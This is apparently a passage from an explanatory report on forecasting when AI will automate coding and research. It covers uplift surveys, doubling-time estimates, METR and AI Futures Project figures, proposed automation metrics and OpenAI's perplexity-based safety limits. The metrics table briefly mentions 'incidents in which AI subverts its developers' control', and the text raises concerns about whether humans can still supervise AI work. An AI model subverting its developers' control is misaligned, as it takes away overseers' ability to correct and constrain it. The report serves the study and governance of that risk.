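| None | – | May 2028 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | February 2030 |
| Present uplift | 1.5 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift needed | 32 | September 2028 |

METR measured 1.04 among the newcomers in its second trial, and the director treats that figure as something like a lower bound. The 32 is the median from the group's full model, and he thinks it is a little too high. Errors in the doubling time have a large effect because they apply to every doubling, whereas halving the present excess adds only one doubling.

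The evidence for the doubling time is thin and starts from two Anthropic surveys. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users was 1.25. In the second survey, seven months later, the geometric mean was 4. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Its director settled on five months, partly because colleagues he respects have the impression that growth is slower.

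He argues that exaggeration by Anthropic's staff shouldn't distort the doubling time unless it has been getting worse. But the first survey's answer is so close to 1 that a small error in it would change the doubling time a lot. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5, the excess over 1 grew sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the uncorrected doubling time is 2.7 months. The two surveys also polled different groups of people.

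All three anchors gave similar dates, which is a weak reason for confidence, though the director takes some from it. He chose the values for all three by judgement, and all three rely on the same forecast of how fast AI capability will grow, so an error in that forecast would move every date in the same direction. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

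They also compare events with *AI 2027*. By August they thought reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Uplift was well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, thezvi concluded that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Whether progress appears ahead of or behind the scenario can therefore depend on the measure used.

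All the group's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A government order or a pause like OpenAI's in September would delay the real date even if every estimate were right. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

### From faster coding to faster research

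The weakest step in these forecasts is the inference from coding speed to research speed. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, as Kwa assumes, and coding becomes 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, they work 1.9 times as fast overall. If progress depends equally on their work and on chips, the company speeds up by a factor of only 1.4. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic has already sped up by a factor of 1.9, and its coding uplift is probably well below 20. Agents must be helping with more than code, or something other than agents must account for a good part of the acceleration. Until somebody measures which, forecasters can infer a modest or a dramatic change from the same coding uplift.

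A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project update questions whether a speed-up can show that engineers are dispensable. An engineer who still had to do 5% of her work by hand while agents did the rest instantly would be 20 times as fast as before. But the agents would finish nothing without her, so her employer wouldn't dismiss her.

The group's full model handles research separately and includes "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers, and these results influenced two of the forecasters' estimates. In Anthropic's own next-step test, however, its models rarely improved on a researcher who had chosen well. The August version of the group's model also accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI model with an improved algorithm, which makes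 a very fast acceleration less likely. Halstead adds that growth in uplift could slow if AI's reliability and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a harder milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone could reasonably expect an automated coder in 2028 and this second milestone decades later, but only if they think that automated coding does little to speed up research, or that faster research takes a long time to produce ability in other fields.

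Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes an earlier step, the estimate of what AI can already do. Benchmarks need answers that a program can mark, so they favour tidy tasks over the messy ones of everyday work. Naam compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The length of research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

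Four months is a short period, and the objection applies mainly to the time-horizon anchor, which the AI Futures Project already trusts less than uplift. An agent that often needs help can still save a lot of time. But at an uplift of 20, an engineer can spend only three minutes on work that used to take her an hour. She can't work that fast if she often has to help her agents, so Naam's data are a reason to doubt that the excess will keep doubling every five months.

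### Better measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose metrics and recommend who should collect each one. The table lists the metrics most directly relevant to pace.

| Metric | Who should collect it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies | Results from Anthropic and METR |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Companies, using surveys that outsiders design | Anthropic's polls |
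| How researchers divide their time | Companies, using software that outsiders build | No figures from frontier developers |
| Number of researchers | Companies and outside researchers | Mostly outside estimates |
| How companies divide computing power between uses | Companies, outside researchers and governments | Outside estimates and a few ratios from OpenAI |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips | Companies and governments | Mostly secret |
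| Incidents in which AI subverts its developers' control | Companies and governments | Accounts of some serious cases |

Tests and surveys are the best-covered metrics, but assessing the weak link depends on the metrics in the middle of the table. Data on time use would show how much of a project coding tools can speed up, and figures on computing power and capital would help show how far chips hold researchers back. Chan and colleagues consider staff numbers, computing power and capital share relatively straightforward for companies to track, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the effort of collecting the figures. They suggest that companies could give sensitive figures only to auditors or officials, and that governments could publish totals for the whole industry.

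They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still supervise the work. No single metric is enough. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

Outsiders can estimate some of this from public records. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using language models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

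METR's "expenditure horizon" measures labour, chips and the cost of running agents in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains it as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where it cost people about $2,500 to make training 1% faster, the six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Unlike uplift, this measure accounts for the trade-off between people and chips. However, METR tried it on only this task, and based its human costs on two contributors' recollections and an AI's estimates. Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

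### OpenAI's perplexity curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their base models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This measure needs neither surveys nor test tasks. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and with natural logarithms, a model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% would score 0.92.

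OpenAI associates certain scores with new abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column gives each score as the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 made good use of step-by-step reasoning |
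| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities, of an unknown kind |

OpenAI published scores for 13 models tested on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to those scores. The score fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

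This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because perplexity captures progress in pretraining, and most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came later in the process. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During those years, reasoning models made the ECI rise faster. In 2026, perplexity improved much faster while the public ECI trend stayed roughly steady.

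Coding agents are probably not the main reason for the steeper curve. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI, in a footnote, mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and credits automation only in part. OpenAI adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated ideas and spare computing power within months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits OpenAI's footnote, and if it is right, the fast decline should slow once the backlog runs out.

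The way progress is measured may also account for part of the bend. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that it does. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the scores could hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the progress in 2026 look more sudden.

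The training data matter too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss on one fixed text isn't a fair test of models that learned from different data. OpenAI's test has this problem, since a model trained on more code would score better on OpenAI's codebase even if it were no better in general. Later OpenAI models may also predict the codebase especially well if earlier ones wrote some of it.

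Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thinks AI could help produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. One METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers this to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

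But Pachocki acknowledges that a developer could stay within such a limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. He also cautions that companies use different test sets and training data, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Near that lowest score, a small improvement in perplexity could bring a large gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki hasn't proposed a number or a date for the first limit.

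Anthropic replied with its own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Even without a common scale, forecasters can compare each company's curve with its own past, which is enough to reveal a change of pace.

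### Evaluators inside the companies

A published curve still doesn't show what caused it. METR could investigate causes at Anthropic because the company showed its staff data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for future models. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

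Full access didn't remove the uncertainty either. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. An evaluator inside a company could still give forecasters some of the numbers they lack, such as the share of a typical project's time spent waiting for chips, without revealing what the project was. METR has made this kind of assessment only at Anthropic, so outsiders can rely only on OpenAI's own account of how much its agents contributed to the steep curve of 2026.
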